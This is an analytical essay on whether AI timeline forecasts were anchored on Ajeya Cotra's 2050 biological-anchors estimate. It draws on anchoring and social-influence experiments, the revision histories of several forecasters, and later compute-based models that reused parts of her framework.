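The evidence for anchoring is weaker when people merely happen to see a number. In 2008, Critcher and Gilovich asked 207 people what share of a new smartphone's sales would be in the United States. The mean answer was 58.1% when the phone was called P97 and 51.9% when it was called P17. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 6,826 people and found means of 49.9% and 49.0% respectively, a difference (d = 0.04) that could not be distinguished from zero. Because the numbers on a keyboard might interfere,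 11 sites used paper, as the original study had. At those sites, the P97 group gave slightly lower answers than the P17 group.

*Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks et al., 2020) reported three more studies of this kind and also found no reliable effect, although the standard two-question method still produced clear anchoring in their participants. Shanks and colleagues concluded that anchoring may be limited to situations in which people have to think explicitly about the number. If so, someone who spent an afternoon deciding whether 2050 was too late, which is roughly what participants do in the standard experiments, is more likely to be anchored than someone who once scrolled past "2050" in a headline.

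*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average difference of about 0.83 standard deviations between the estimates of people who saw high anchors and those who saw low ones. The effect remains large after correction for publication bias. If forecasts within each group had a standard deviation of 10 years, the two groups would end up about eight years apart. But about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. Effects were smaller or absent when the anchors were incidental or random numbers, and smaller when participants had incentives or help in avoiding bias. The finding on incentives doesn't fit well with what Tversky and Kahneman reported about payment.

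Research on prices also suggests that relevant anchors have more influence. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay for goods or accept for giving them up, and found a moderate overall effect that was stronger when the anchor was not random. Cotra's 2050 was a considered answer to the same question later forecasters were asking, so the failures to find anchoring with phone names are little reason to think it did not influence them. However, a relevant number also deserves some weight, and most of these experiments were not designed to measure how much.

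### Seeing other people's estimates

Experiments on social influence resemble AI forecasting more closely, because the number people see comes from someone who was trying to answer the same question. In one of the most discussed, Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing (2011) asked 144 students in Switzerland to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in the country in 2006. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) explain in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* that each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, students saw a summary of their group's estimates for a third of the questions, every individual estimate for another third, and no new information for the rest.

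When students saw other estimates, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not really improve. An outsider looking at the last round would have had little reason to suspect that the students knew no more than before.

National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes an experiment in which a researcher named King asked people at a university open day to guess the number of sweets in a jar. The jar held 752, and the median of 82 independent guesses was 751. Other groups first learned the previous person's guess, a random earlier guess or the average so far. Their medians ranged from 882 to 1,109, between 17% and 47% too high.

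The Swiss result surprised Gürçay and her colleagues, because older research on structured group discussion had usually found benefits. They suspected that the students in the Swiss study had needed reasons as well as numbers. So they gave 16 estimation questions to students at the University of Pennsylvania, with 92 to 96 in each of three conditions. In one condition, students worked alone and answered twice. In the other two, groups of 8 to 10 saw each other's first estimates and confidence ratings, and had 90 seconds to discuss them in an online chat before answering again privately. The researchers paid one set of discussion groups for individual accuracy and the other for the accuracy of the group's median.

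Students who answered a second time on their own did not become significantly more accurate on any question. After discussion, individual estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, however the researchers paid participants. For the height of the world's tallest building, the median error fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148 feet in the individually paid groups but barely changed among students working alone. Estimates also converged on most questions, as they had in Switzerland.

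Gürçay and colleagues proposed a simple model of what the students were doing:

second estimate = (c/n) × own first estimate + ((n − c)/n) × group median

Here n is the size of the group and c is the number of other members the student expects to do worse than her. Someone in a group of 10 who expects to beat six others gives her own estimate a weight of 0.6 and the median a weight of 0.4. This is the same weighted average as in the formula for anchoring, but with a sensible reason for the weight. People who moved their estimates towards the group's were often right to do so.

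The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because the improvements at Pennsylvania were in individuals' errors, whereas Lorenz and his colleagues studied the crowd's error. Other studies have also produced conflicting results, and *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) attributes some of the conflict to how people's first guesses are distributed.

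*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2020) reports a field experiment on Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. Da and Huang tracked how much information, including other users' forecasts, each user viewed before entering a forecast. Users who viewed more put less weight on what they privately knew. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because it left out some of their private knowledge.

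Users chose what to read, so this pattern could have reflected differences between careful and careless people. Da and Huang therefore arranged with Estimize to restrict what users could see for randomly selected stocks and users. The consensus was more accurate when users forecast independently. Because of this result, Estimize began in November 2015 to hide other people's estimates until a user had entered their own. Metaculus has shown forecasters its community prediction on many questions, which is closer to Estimize's earlier practice.

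The figures from the earlier worked example show why this happens. Suppose ten forecasters with independent errors of about 10 years all read one report with an error of about 12, and each gives it the correct weight of 0.4. Each of them reduces her own typical error from 10 years to

√((0.6 × 10)² + (0.4 × 12)²) ≈ 7.7 years

The average of ten forecasts made without the report would have a typical error of 10/√10, or about 3.2 years. With the report, it is

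√((0.6 × 10)²/10 + (0.4 × 12)²) ≈ 5.2 years

Averaging the ten forecasts still cancels most of the individual errors, but it cannot remove the error they all took from the report. The group has therefore done worse even though each person followed Bayes' rule. So if Cotra's report made the average AI forecast less accurate, that would not show that anybody anchored on it. The loss of accuracy would still matter to people who treated the average as the combined judgement of many independent forecasters.

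### Professional economic forecasters

Most participants in these experiments were students or passers-by who had no special reason to care about the questions. Economists who forecast for a living have expertise, reputations to protect and regular feedback, so one might expect them to do better.

Campbell and Sharpe's 2009 study of monthly economic statistics gives some reason for doubt. They found that consensus forecasts leaned towards the values of previous months across a broad range of statistics, and that some of the resulting errors were large and predictable. Suppose employment has been growing by 100,000 jobs a month and the best available forecast for next month is 200,000. If the consensus gives a weight of 0.25 to the recent average and the rest to the best forecast, it will be 175,000, and anyone who knows about this tendency can expect the actual figure to be higher.

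Investors with money at stake apparently knew that the published consensus was anchored and corrected for it. Campbell and Sharpe found that bond yields reacted only to the part of the surprise that could not have been predicted from the bias. This suggests that the anchoring comes more from habits in what forecasters publish or how they work than from a general inability to see past last month's figures. Hess and Orbe's objection that analysts may know more than the test allows for also still applies.

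The wider economic literature is about forecasters who revise too slowly. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared errors in the average forecast with its latest revision:

outcome − F_t = a + b(F_t − F_(t−1)) + error

If the average forecast fully reflected everything known at the time, b would be zero. For professional forecasts of American inflation over the coming year, b was about 1.2. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation turned out, on average, 1.2 points higher than the new forecast. The forecasters had made only 1/(1 + 1.2), or about 45%, of the revision needed.

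Coibion and Gorodnichenko preferred to explain this by the slow arrival of information, though it could also be read as anchoring on the previous forecast with a w of about 0.55. Their explanation has two versions. In the first, only about 45% of forecasters update in any quarter, but those who do update completely, so the average forecaster updates every six to seven months. In the second, everyone updates all the time but sees only a noisy version of the news, and so rationally gives it a weight of about 0.45. Either version would produce the same b without anyone anchoring on an old number.

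They also found that forecasters absorbed news faster in some economic conditions than in others, particularly after a recession had begun. This would make sense if following the news takes effort and people do more of it when more is happening. A fixed psychological tendency to stay close to old forecasts would not obviously produce this pattern. Simple anchoring also does not easily explain the finding that individual forecasters often over-react to news while their average forecast under-reacts.

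For AI timelines, the slow-information explanation is plausible enough that it should be ruled out first. Many people who have published timeline forecasts have other jobs, and some may revisit the question only once every year or two. Such a group would be slow to update its forecasts in response to the language models of 2022 and 2023, even if none of its members had heard of Cotra.

### From these experiments to dates for AI

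No published experiment appears to have randomly shown some AI forecasters, but not others, an earlier forecast of when TAI or AGI would arrive. The closest comparison comes from the 2016 survey of 352 AI experts that Alexander cited. Katja Grace and her colleagues randomly assigned some respondents to give the year by which the probability would reach a given level, and others to give the probability at a given number of years ahead. Those asked for probabilities tended to give answers that implied later dates.

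Tversky and Kahneman had found that the same two formats produce different estimates. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, they asked one group for a value that the true figure had a 10% or a 90% chance of falling below. They gave a second group the first group's median answers and asked for the odds that the true figure was above or below each one. If the format made no difference, the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from even odds, or from the value in the question, and adjust too little.

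That explanation doesn't fit the AI survey particularly well. Starting from even odds should raise the low probabilities people give for the near future, and so make the dates earlier. The survey result does show that AI experts' dates depend on how the question is asked, which implies that many have no firm date in mind, but it isn't evidence about whether they anchored on 2050.

A direct experiment would give one random half of a group a report with a median of 2040 and the other half a similar report with a median of 2060. If the groups then gave medians of 2041 and 2047, the anchoring index would be 6/20, or 0.3. But both reports would contain arguments, and readers might be right to give them that much weight. To isolate anchoring, the researchers would have to tell both groups afterwards that the dates were invented and see how much of the six-year gap remained.

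Existing experiments are an uncertain guide to whether AI forecasters anchor on earlier reports. Participants usually answer within minutes of seeing the anchor, whereas AI forecasters may publish a date years after reading Cotra's report, with plenty of time to forget the number or to build a whole view of the subject around it. The long wait to learn whether a forecast was right probably makes anchoring worse. An economist who leans too far towards last month's figure finds out within weeks and can learn from it. Nobody has yet had a TAI forecast proved right or wrong, and a forecaster has little to gain financially from moving her median from 2045 to 2038.

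It is harder to tell whether Cotra's arguments strengthened or weakened anchoring. A reader who works through the report can see that the forecast date depends on the effective horizon length, decide that Cotra's weights are wrong and discard the date. Participants given a number from a wheel had no such reasoning to examine. The Pennsylvania students also improved when they could exchange reasons. On the other hand, a long and careful argument gives people more grounds to trust its conclusion, even if they have only read a summary. If Epoch AI was right that few people had read the whole report, many forecasters encountered the date more as a recommendation than as the result of an argument they had examined.

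Finally, few people publish AI timelines, and many of them know each other. They read the same forums and hear about each other's changes of mind, so their forecasts resemble successive rounds in the Swiss experiment more than the separate guesses of 82 visitors to an open day. They would also be difficult to experiment on, since almost everyone who has worked seriously on AI timelines since 2020 already knows Cotra's median.

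## How individual forecasters changed their dates, and why they say they did

Cotra, Karnofsky, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have all changed their AI timelines since 2020 and given some explanation. Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. All four knew about Cotra's 2050 estimate, so their forecasts can't show what someone who never saw it would have predicted. Their records still show how far they moved from that date and the reasons they gave.

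### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

In August 2022, about two years after she finished most of the work on her report, Cotra moved her median for TAI from roughly 2050 to roughly 2040. She also raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The size of this change is easiest to see in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 0.538 / 0.176 ≈ 3.05

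Cotra took this to mean that everything she had observed or worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

Cotra changed the later part of her forecast much less. Her probability of TAI by 2050 rose from about 50% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Some readers found it strange that her probability rose by almost 4 percentage points a year in the late 2030s but only 1 a year in the 2040s. Anchoring could produce this pattern if new evidence raised her near-term probabilities while she kept her later ones close to her 2020 figures. Cotra instead explained that if the models that made her expect TAI fairly soon were wrong, she would fall back on simple priors, under which the probability climbs very slowly.

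Her most important reason for the revision was a change in what she thought a transformative model would have to do, which had little to do with new AI systems. In 2020 she had imagined that it would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine learning researchers and engineers, since those systems could then speed up the development of the other abilities. For example, if automated researchers made the field ten times faster, an AI scientist that was ten years away would take only one year to build.

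The lower bar also weakened her case for long training horizons. She had expected a transformative model to need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, and had thought that training this ability would require long tasks, which pushed her median effective horizon length up to several subjective hours. A system that mainly writes and tests code might not need this ability. She therefore put explicit weight on a model trained much like the language model GPT-3 but scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second. Her old short-horizon hypothesis averaged about 32 seconds, so this scenario needs roughly a thirtieth as much computation.

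She gave other reasons for an earlier date. Profitable AI might attract more research spending than her trend lines allowed for, and AI might do some of the research itself. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had already assumed an 80% chance that scaling would work, so she learned little from this. Progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted, and she thought she might be giving that too little weight. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten. DeepMind's Chinchilla results were a reason for a later date, because they suggested that a model of a given size needs more data than she had assumed. Overall, though, she thought the reasons for later dates were much weaker than those for earlier ones.

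We can use the price correction to check roughly whether ten years was a large enough move. In the earlier worked example for the medium-horizon hypothesis, the median requirement became affordable in 2045. With ten times as much computation per dollar and nothing else changed, it becomes affordable in 2040, when $180 billion would buy about 4.6 × 10³¹ FLOP against a requirement of 3 × 10³¹. On that hypothesis, the correction alone moves the date about five years earlier. It was the last reason on her list, which she ordered roughly by importance, so only about five years are left for all the reasons above it. Perhaps those reasons were individually small, the reasons for later dates offset them, or she moved less than her own reasons implied.

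Cotra wrote that she faced "sluggish updating incentives", because the more she changed her mind, the less reasonable her old view would look. She thought the best way to protect her standing might be to hold out some hope that she had been right all along. This incentive is closer to herding than to anchoring because it works through reputation, although it gave her reason to stay near her own earlier date rather than other people's.

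She also described pressure in the opposite direction. Most of her social circle believed in short timelines, and for two years people had constantly told her that hers were too long. She had rarely heard that they were too short, though she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have said so. She guessed that the revision might have brought her near the median of the people she spent most time with, or left her timelines still longer than theirs. If both pressures were real, her 2040 date was a compromise between them and the evidence, and we can't tell from the date how much each contributed.

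### What Cotra has forecast since

Cotra has since mostly forecast milestones narrower than TAI. In an exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, she gave a weaker milestone a 25% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given TAI about an 11% chance of arriving by 2032.

In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She meant that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance that an AI would outperform the leading human expert in every field. She told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she expected systems that beat the best humans at any remote computer task to arrive in the early 2030s.

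In another 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she defines parity as the point at which losing the AIs would slow AI research more than losing all the humans would. She expected AIs to become barely able to continue the research alone within a couple of years and to reach parity a couple of years after that, which puts parity around 2030. If automating most AI research is enough to be transformative, as she argued in 2022, parity is the closest thing to TAI in her recent forecasts, and her date has moved about another ten years earlier.

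Unlike all of these, Cotra's shorter-range predictions can be checked against outcomes. METR, where she now works, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take on software tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the record was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

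This looks a lot like anchoring on a small scale. She started from the number that an old trend implied and adjusted it by a few hours, when by her later estimate she should have multiplied it by five. But one miss is weak evidence, and her mistakes the year before don't fit the same pattern. Someone who is always slow to abandon old numbers should err in the same direction each time. For 2025, she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated the leading AI companies' annualised revenue, predicting $17 billion when it reached about $30 billion.

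In her latest public assessment, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026), Cotra scored ten of her January predictions and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. She was still deciding what this meant for her larger forecasts and didn't think she should raise them mechanically. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI. People whose views she respected had also told her in January that her predictions were too bullish.

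### Karnofsky's two dates

In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and just over 10% by 2036. In December 2025 Yudkowsky started a discussion of Open Philanthropy's past views, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where Karnofsky reportedly replied that he had given more than 50% by about 2031. If that figure is right and describes a similar event, his median moved nearly thirty years earlier in four years, and his probability for 2036 rose from just over 10% to more than 50%.

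A change that large is hard to explain if he was strongly attached to his earlier date, but two figures aren't enough to tell whether he moved in one jump or in many small steps. He had also deliberately allowed for the burden of proof in his 2060 date, so he may have changed it partly because he felt less need for caution.

### Kokotajlo and the spreadsheet

Kokotajlo moved his forecast away from around 2050 earlier than the others did. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his and Lifland's medians for AGI. The group now defines AGI as "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

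| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
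| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The earlier entries don't all concern the same event. Kokotajlo's 2030 was his median for passing the "point of no return", and one of his 2027 forecasts was for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Lifland's first two medians were for transformative AI (TAI).

Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020, the year Cotra released her draft. He changed the parameters in her spreadsheet, got a median near 2030, and says using the model changed his intuitions. Someone who heard him argue for ten-year timelines in a 2022 talk remembers him saying he stood on Cotra's shoulders.

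Others have objected that Kokotajlo chose the parameters by intuition, so the spreadsheet only reproduced what he already believed. The objection has some force, because a median of 2030 requires large changes to Cotra's parameters, and no measurement in 2020 could have settled whether changes that large were right. On her original assumptions about spending and prices, the largest affordable training run in 2030 is about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even after ten years of algorithmic progress, a median of 2030 would need the typical training requirement to be at least 100,000 times lower than her estimate, unless Kokotajlo also sped up the other trends.

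He answers that working with the model also changed what he found plausible. This is believable, because a person with no opinion about the year 2030 can still have a fairly strong one about whether a given amount of computation would be enough, and the spreadsheet turns that opinion into a date. The timing fits his account, but OpenAI also released GPT-3 that summer, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much the spreadsheet contributed. Either way, he used Cotra's framework but rejected her median.

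After 2022 his forecasts clustered around a different year, 2027, which was his median in both December 2022 and January 2025. If he had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, two years without it would have moved his median to 2029. He may have thought that progress in those years justified keeping the earlier date, or he may simply have grown used to saying 2027.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had tried to depict what they thought most likely for the timeline and other large questions. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by publication in April 2025, and to the end of 2030 by January 2026. The passage of time would explain only about a year of the change during 2025. For the rest, he cited work by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic on the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing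 real work, a conversation with Greenblatt, and progress that was somewhat slower than in the scenario.

The wider record for 2025 partly supports him. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had expected more progress than there was, though Epoch AI thought this shouldn't change their views much as a group.

### Lifland's route through 2050

In 2021 Lifland's median was 2060, and his timelines were roughly the same as Karnofsky's. He discounted short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety were likely to be biased towards them. In July 2022 he moved to about 2050 because he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH, a benchmark of mathematical problem-solving, and MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge.

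His new median was the same as Cotra's original one, but he gave about a 20% chance by 2036 where she had given 15%, and he named specific results that had surprised him. He published his revision about a month before she moved her median to 2040, so he wasn't following that change.

He cannot fully explain the next two changes. By January 2024 his median was 2038. He says he forgets exactly why, but suggests faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4, and "perhaps further digesting Ajeya's update". He moved to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. If he remembers correctly, other people's opinions did influence him, but toward an earlier date.

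In December 2024 Lifland moved his date to 2032, after early versions of the group's own model gave earlier dates, and AI systems did better on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering problems, than he had expected. The two versions published with *AI 2027* gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI better than the best human programmers. Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030, because he allowed for mistakes in the model and for other methods that gave later dates. He then added a year to get 2031 for AGI.

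Lifland seems to have been sensible to keep his forecast later than the model's, though the gap could look like anchoring on an older, later forecast. By July 2025 he had moved to 2033 because of corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presented a more thorough replacement, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. The new model's intermediate results had already led Lifland to move his AGI median to 2035. In August 2026 he said he was glad he had pushed his 2025 forecast later than the model's.

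### The AI Futures Project's 2026 updates

Both forecasters reversed direction again in 2026. They now give separate dates for TED-AI and for an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gave these changes:

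| Forecaster and milestone | Median in January | Median in April |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI | December 2030 | about mid-2029 |
| Lifland, automated coder | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
| Lifland, TED-AI | January 2035 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had been assuming that METR's time horizons double every 5.5 months. Based on a revised version of METR's measurements and results from new models, Kokotajlo lowered this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80%-reliability time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

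Kokotajlo and Lifland published the inputs they changed, so we can estimate how far their dates should have moved. Kokotajlo's January median was about 46 months away, enough time for 8.4 doublings at the old rate. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes log₂3, or about 1.6, of them. The other 6.8 take 27 months at the new rate, which gives April 2028, and he published mid-2028. For Lifland, the same calculation gives about the end of 2030, and he published mid-2030. This is simpler than the group's model, in which doublings speed up over time, but neither forecaster seems to have stopped short of what his new inputs implied. They could still have been too cautious when choosing those inputs.

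The AI Futures Project published slightly earlier dates in August 2026, using two further methods to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo thought this factor was about 2 and would need to reach 20, and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of roughly May 2028.

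Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would have given a date of late 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. Deference therefore accounts for part of a half-year difference in his date under this method.

He was struck that all three methods gave almost the same answer, which made him a little more confident. However, the same people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland did look at results from the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when one person's judgement enters into all of them. Alexander had the same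 worry about Cotra's biological anchors.

By August, Kokotajlo's TED-AI median was November 2028, according to figures quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project blog. The reader was puzzled that Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had meanwhile fallen from 25% to 23%. The passage of time could explain the drop. If he had given TED-AI a 2% chance of arriving in the months since his previous forecast, the fact that it hadn't arrived would alone have lowered 25% to 23.5%.

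Kokotajlo also forecasts a third milestone, the full automation of AI research and development. He gave a median of the end of 2028 for it in a late July interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The August forecasts also added the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group had previously been unclear about whether its dates allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, so this clarification may explain some of the difference between its April and August dates.

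Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and share a model, but their TED-AI medians were about four years apart in both January and April, a gap that strong herding would have narrowed more. Lifland told a reader of the AI Futures Project blog that he gave more weight than Kokotajlo did to a return towards a slower trend.

### Slow adjustment or surprising news

If these forecasters were adjusting slowly from 2050, their revisions should mostly go in one direction. Lifland's did up to April 2025, with his median moving from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Those dates are 30, 20, 8, 5, 2 and 1 years from 2030, which is roughly the pattern you would get by correcting about half of the remaining error each time. But choosing 2030 depends on hindsight, and the intervals between his forecasts varied from about four months to a year and a half.

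After that the direction changed twice, with both men moving their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Counting even small changes, Kokotajlo revised his date ten times between 2018 and August 2026. Seven of the nine revisions after the first went in the same direction as the one before. If each direction were equally likely every time, the chance of seven or more would be about 9%. For Lifland, up to April 2026, five of seven went in the same direction, with a corresponding chance of about 23%. These are weak signs of slow adjustment at best. Medians also tend to drift later when nothing happens, which would make successive later revisions more common. The two records aren't independent either, because the men shared evidence and, from late 2024, a model.

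Surprising evidence explains the reversals better than slow adjustment does. In 2025 the two forecasters cited model corrections and disappointing progress, and in 2026 they cited faster progress in coding. Greenblatt, a forecaster outside the group, made a similar change in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he almost doubled his probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, from 15% to a little under 30%, after seeing AI systems complete very large software tasks whose results are easy to check. Both explanations fit Lifland's revisions between 2022 and 2024, since AI repeatedly surprised forecasters in those years and a slow adjuster would also have kept moving his date closer.

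None of this tests for a permanent pull towards 2050, which can leave no pattern in the revisions. The dates themselves put a limit on it, however. A forecaster's independent median for AGI can't be earlier than the present while AGI hasn't arrived. In the weighted-average formula, the weight on 2050 therefore can't be more than

(published median − present year) / (2050 − present year)

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 at the end of 2022, so the most weight he could have given 2050 is (2027 − 2023) / (2050 − 2023), or about 0.15, and only if his own evidence had convinced him that AGI was about to arrive. For Lifland's median of 2031 in April 2025, the limit is 0.24. These limits leave little room for strong anchoring on Cotra's original date. The limits are much higher for Cotra's own median of 2040 in 2022 (0.64) and Lifland's 2038 in January 2024 (0.54). If 2050 made anyone's estimate substantially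 later, it probably did so in those years.

### How far to trust their explanations

Forecasters' dates are generally more reliable than the reasons they give for changing them. Many of Kokotajlo's medians come from statements he made at the time, but the first two do not. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The AI Futures Project later converted these probabilities into medians of 2070 and 2050, but the conversion depends entirely on the shape of a distribution that nobody recorded. The apparent twenty-year move between the two forecasts corresponds to multiplying his odds for 2040 by only about 1.6, half the size of Cotra's change for 2036.

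Memory is also unreliable about recent events. The same history has Kokotajlo joining OpenAI in early 2022 in one entry and late 2022 in the next. Lifland can't fully explain the two changes that moved his median from 2050 to 2035. Those 15 years are more than half of the 29 by which his median came forward between 2021 and April 2025.

Even the reason a forecaster gives at the time may not be the real cause. In February 2025 Kokotajlo said that the argument about benchmarks and gaps had convinced him to move his forecast from 2027 to 2028. But he added that it had probably convinced him only because events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had already shaped his intuitions.

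The most believable parts of these accounts are the unflattering ones. Cotra admitted that she had an incentive to change her mind slowly, and Lifland said that the people around him had changed his date. Neither gained anything by saying so. But forecasters can report only the influences they noticed. A forecaster who in 2022 had anchored on 2050 would probably have remembered weighing the evidence and arriving at a date.

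## Later models that reused parts of the biological anchors report

Several well-known models since 2020 reuse parts of Cotra's. If those parts were wrong, they could have kept the new dates late even if the modellers never considered her median of 2050. Forecasters may misremember why they chose a date, but anyone can change one input in a published model and see how far the date moves.

These models measure progress in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms become ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten in 2020. A modeller has to estimate how much effective compute AGI requires and how quickly the supply grows. The modellers who followed Cotra most closely kept her estimate of the requirement and worked mainly on the supply.

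### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, published the most direct successor, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, in June 2023 (Davidson, 2023). He mainly wanted to know how suddenly AI would transform the economy. He defined AGI as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year.

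Davidson used Cotra's probability distribution for the computation needed to train AGI. A forum summary of Davidson's report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes this distribution as the first and most subjective of the three factors at the core of Cotra's report.

He modelled the supply of effective compute differently. The amount in the largest training run is

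effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

where "software" means the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra had set a fixed rate of improvement for each hypothesis. Davidson calculated progress in software and hardware from the effort that goes into research, using growth models from economics in which further improvements become harder to find. He also let AI do some of the research. As training runs get larger, AI automates more tasks, which speeds up work on algorithms and chips, which makes still larger runs possible. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of the result, calls it a combination of Cotra's framework with earlier models of automation, such as one by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones.

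Davidson guessed that AGI would take about four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more effective compute than an AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, though he thought anything from one order to eight was plausible. In his best-guess scenario, crossing that gap would take about 12 years with human investment alone, but about five with the feedback from automated research.

Davidson's median for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 median from Cotra's model. He attributed the difference to the automation of research, a higher ceiling on spending, and the possibility of automating everything sooner by running AI systems on enormous amounts of computing power. Both models used the same requirement, so these additions account for the whole difference.

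The estimates of 2043 and 2053 are not independent, because an error in Cotra's distribution would affect both. Davidson did not start from Cotra's date and adjust it, but averaging the two dates would still count Cotra's judgement about the requirement twice.

### GATE and the AI Futures Model

Epoch AI later built GATE, an economic model of AI automation. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE and Davidson's model both use the biological anchors report's method to determine the training requirement, then model how automating AI research would bring AGI forward. If that method puts the requirement too high, both models share the error, and comparing them won't reveal it.

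Researchers were using the brain to forecast AI long before Cotra. The AI Futures Project traces the approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their forecasts on the number of operations a brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing in about 2000, each predicted the late 2020s. Brain-based forecasts have ranged from 2010 to the 2050s, so the approach doesn't always produce a mid-century date.

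The AI Futures Model, published by Kokotajlo and Lifland's group in December 2025, keeps effective compute and the feedback from automated research, but bases its requirement on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. The modellers estimate how long a task an AI would have to manage before it could replace a company's programmers, then extrapolate to estimate when AI will reach that length. The model then simulates how automated coding speeds up research and how AI improves at judging which experiments are worth running.

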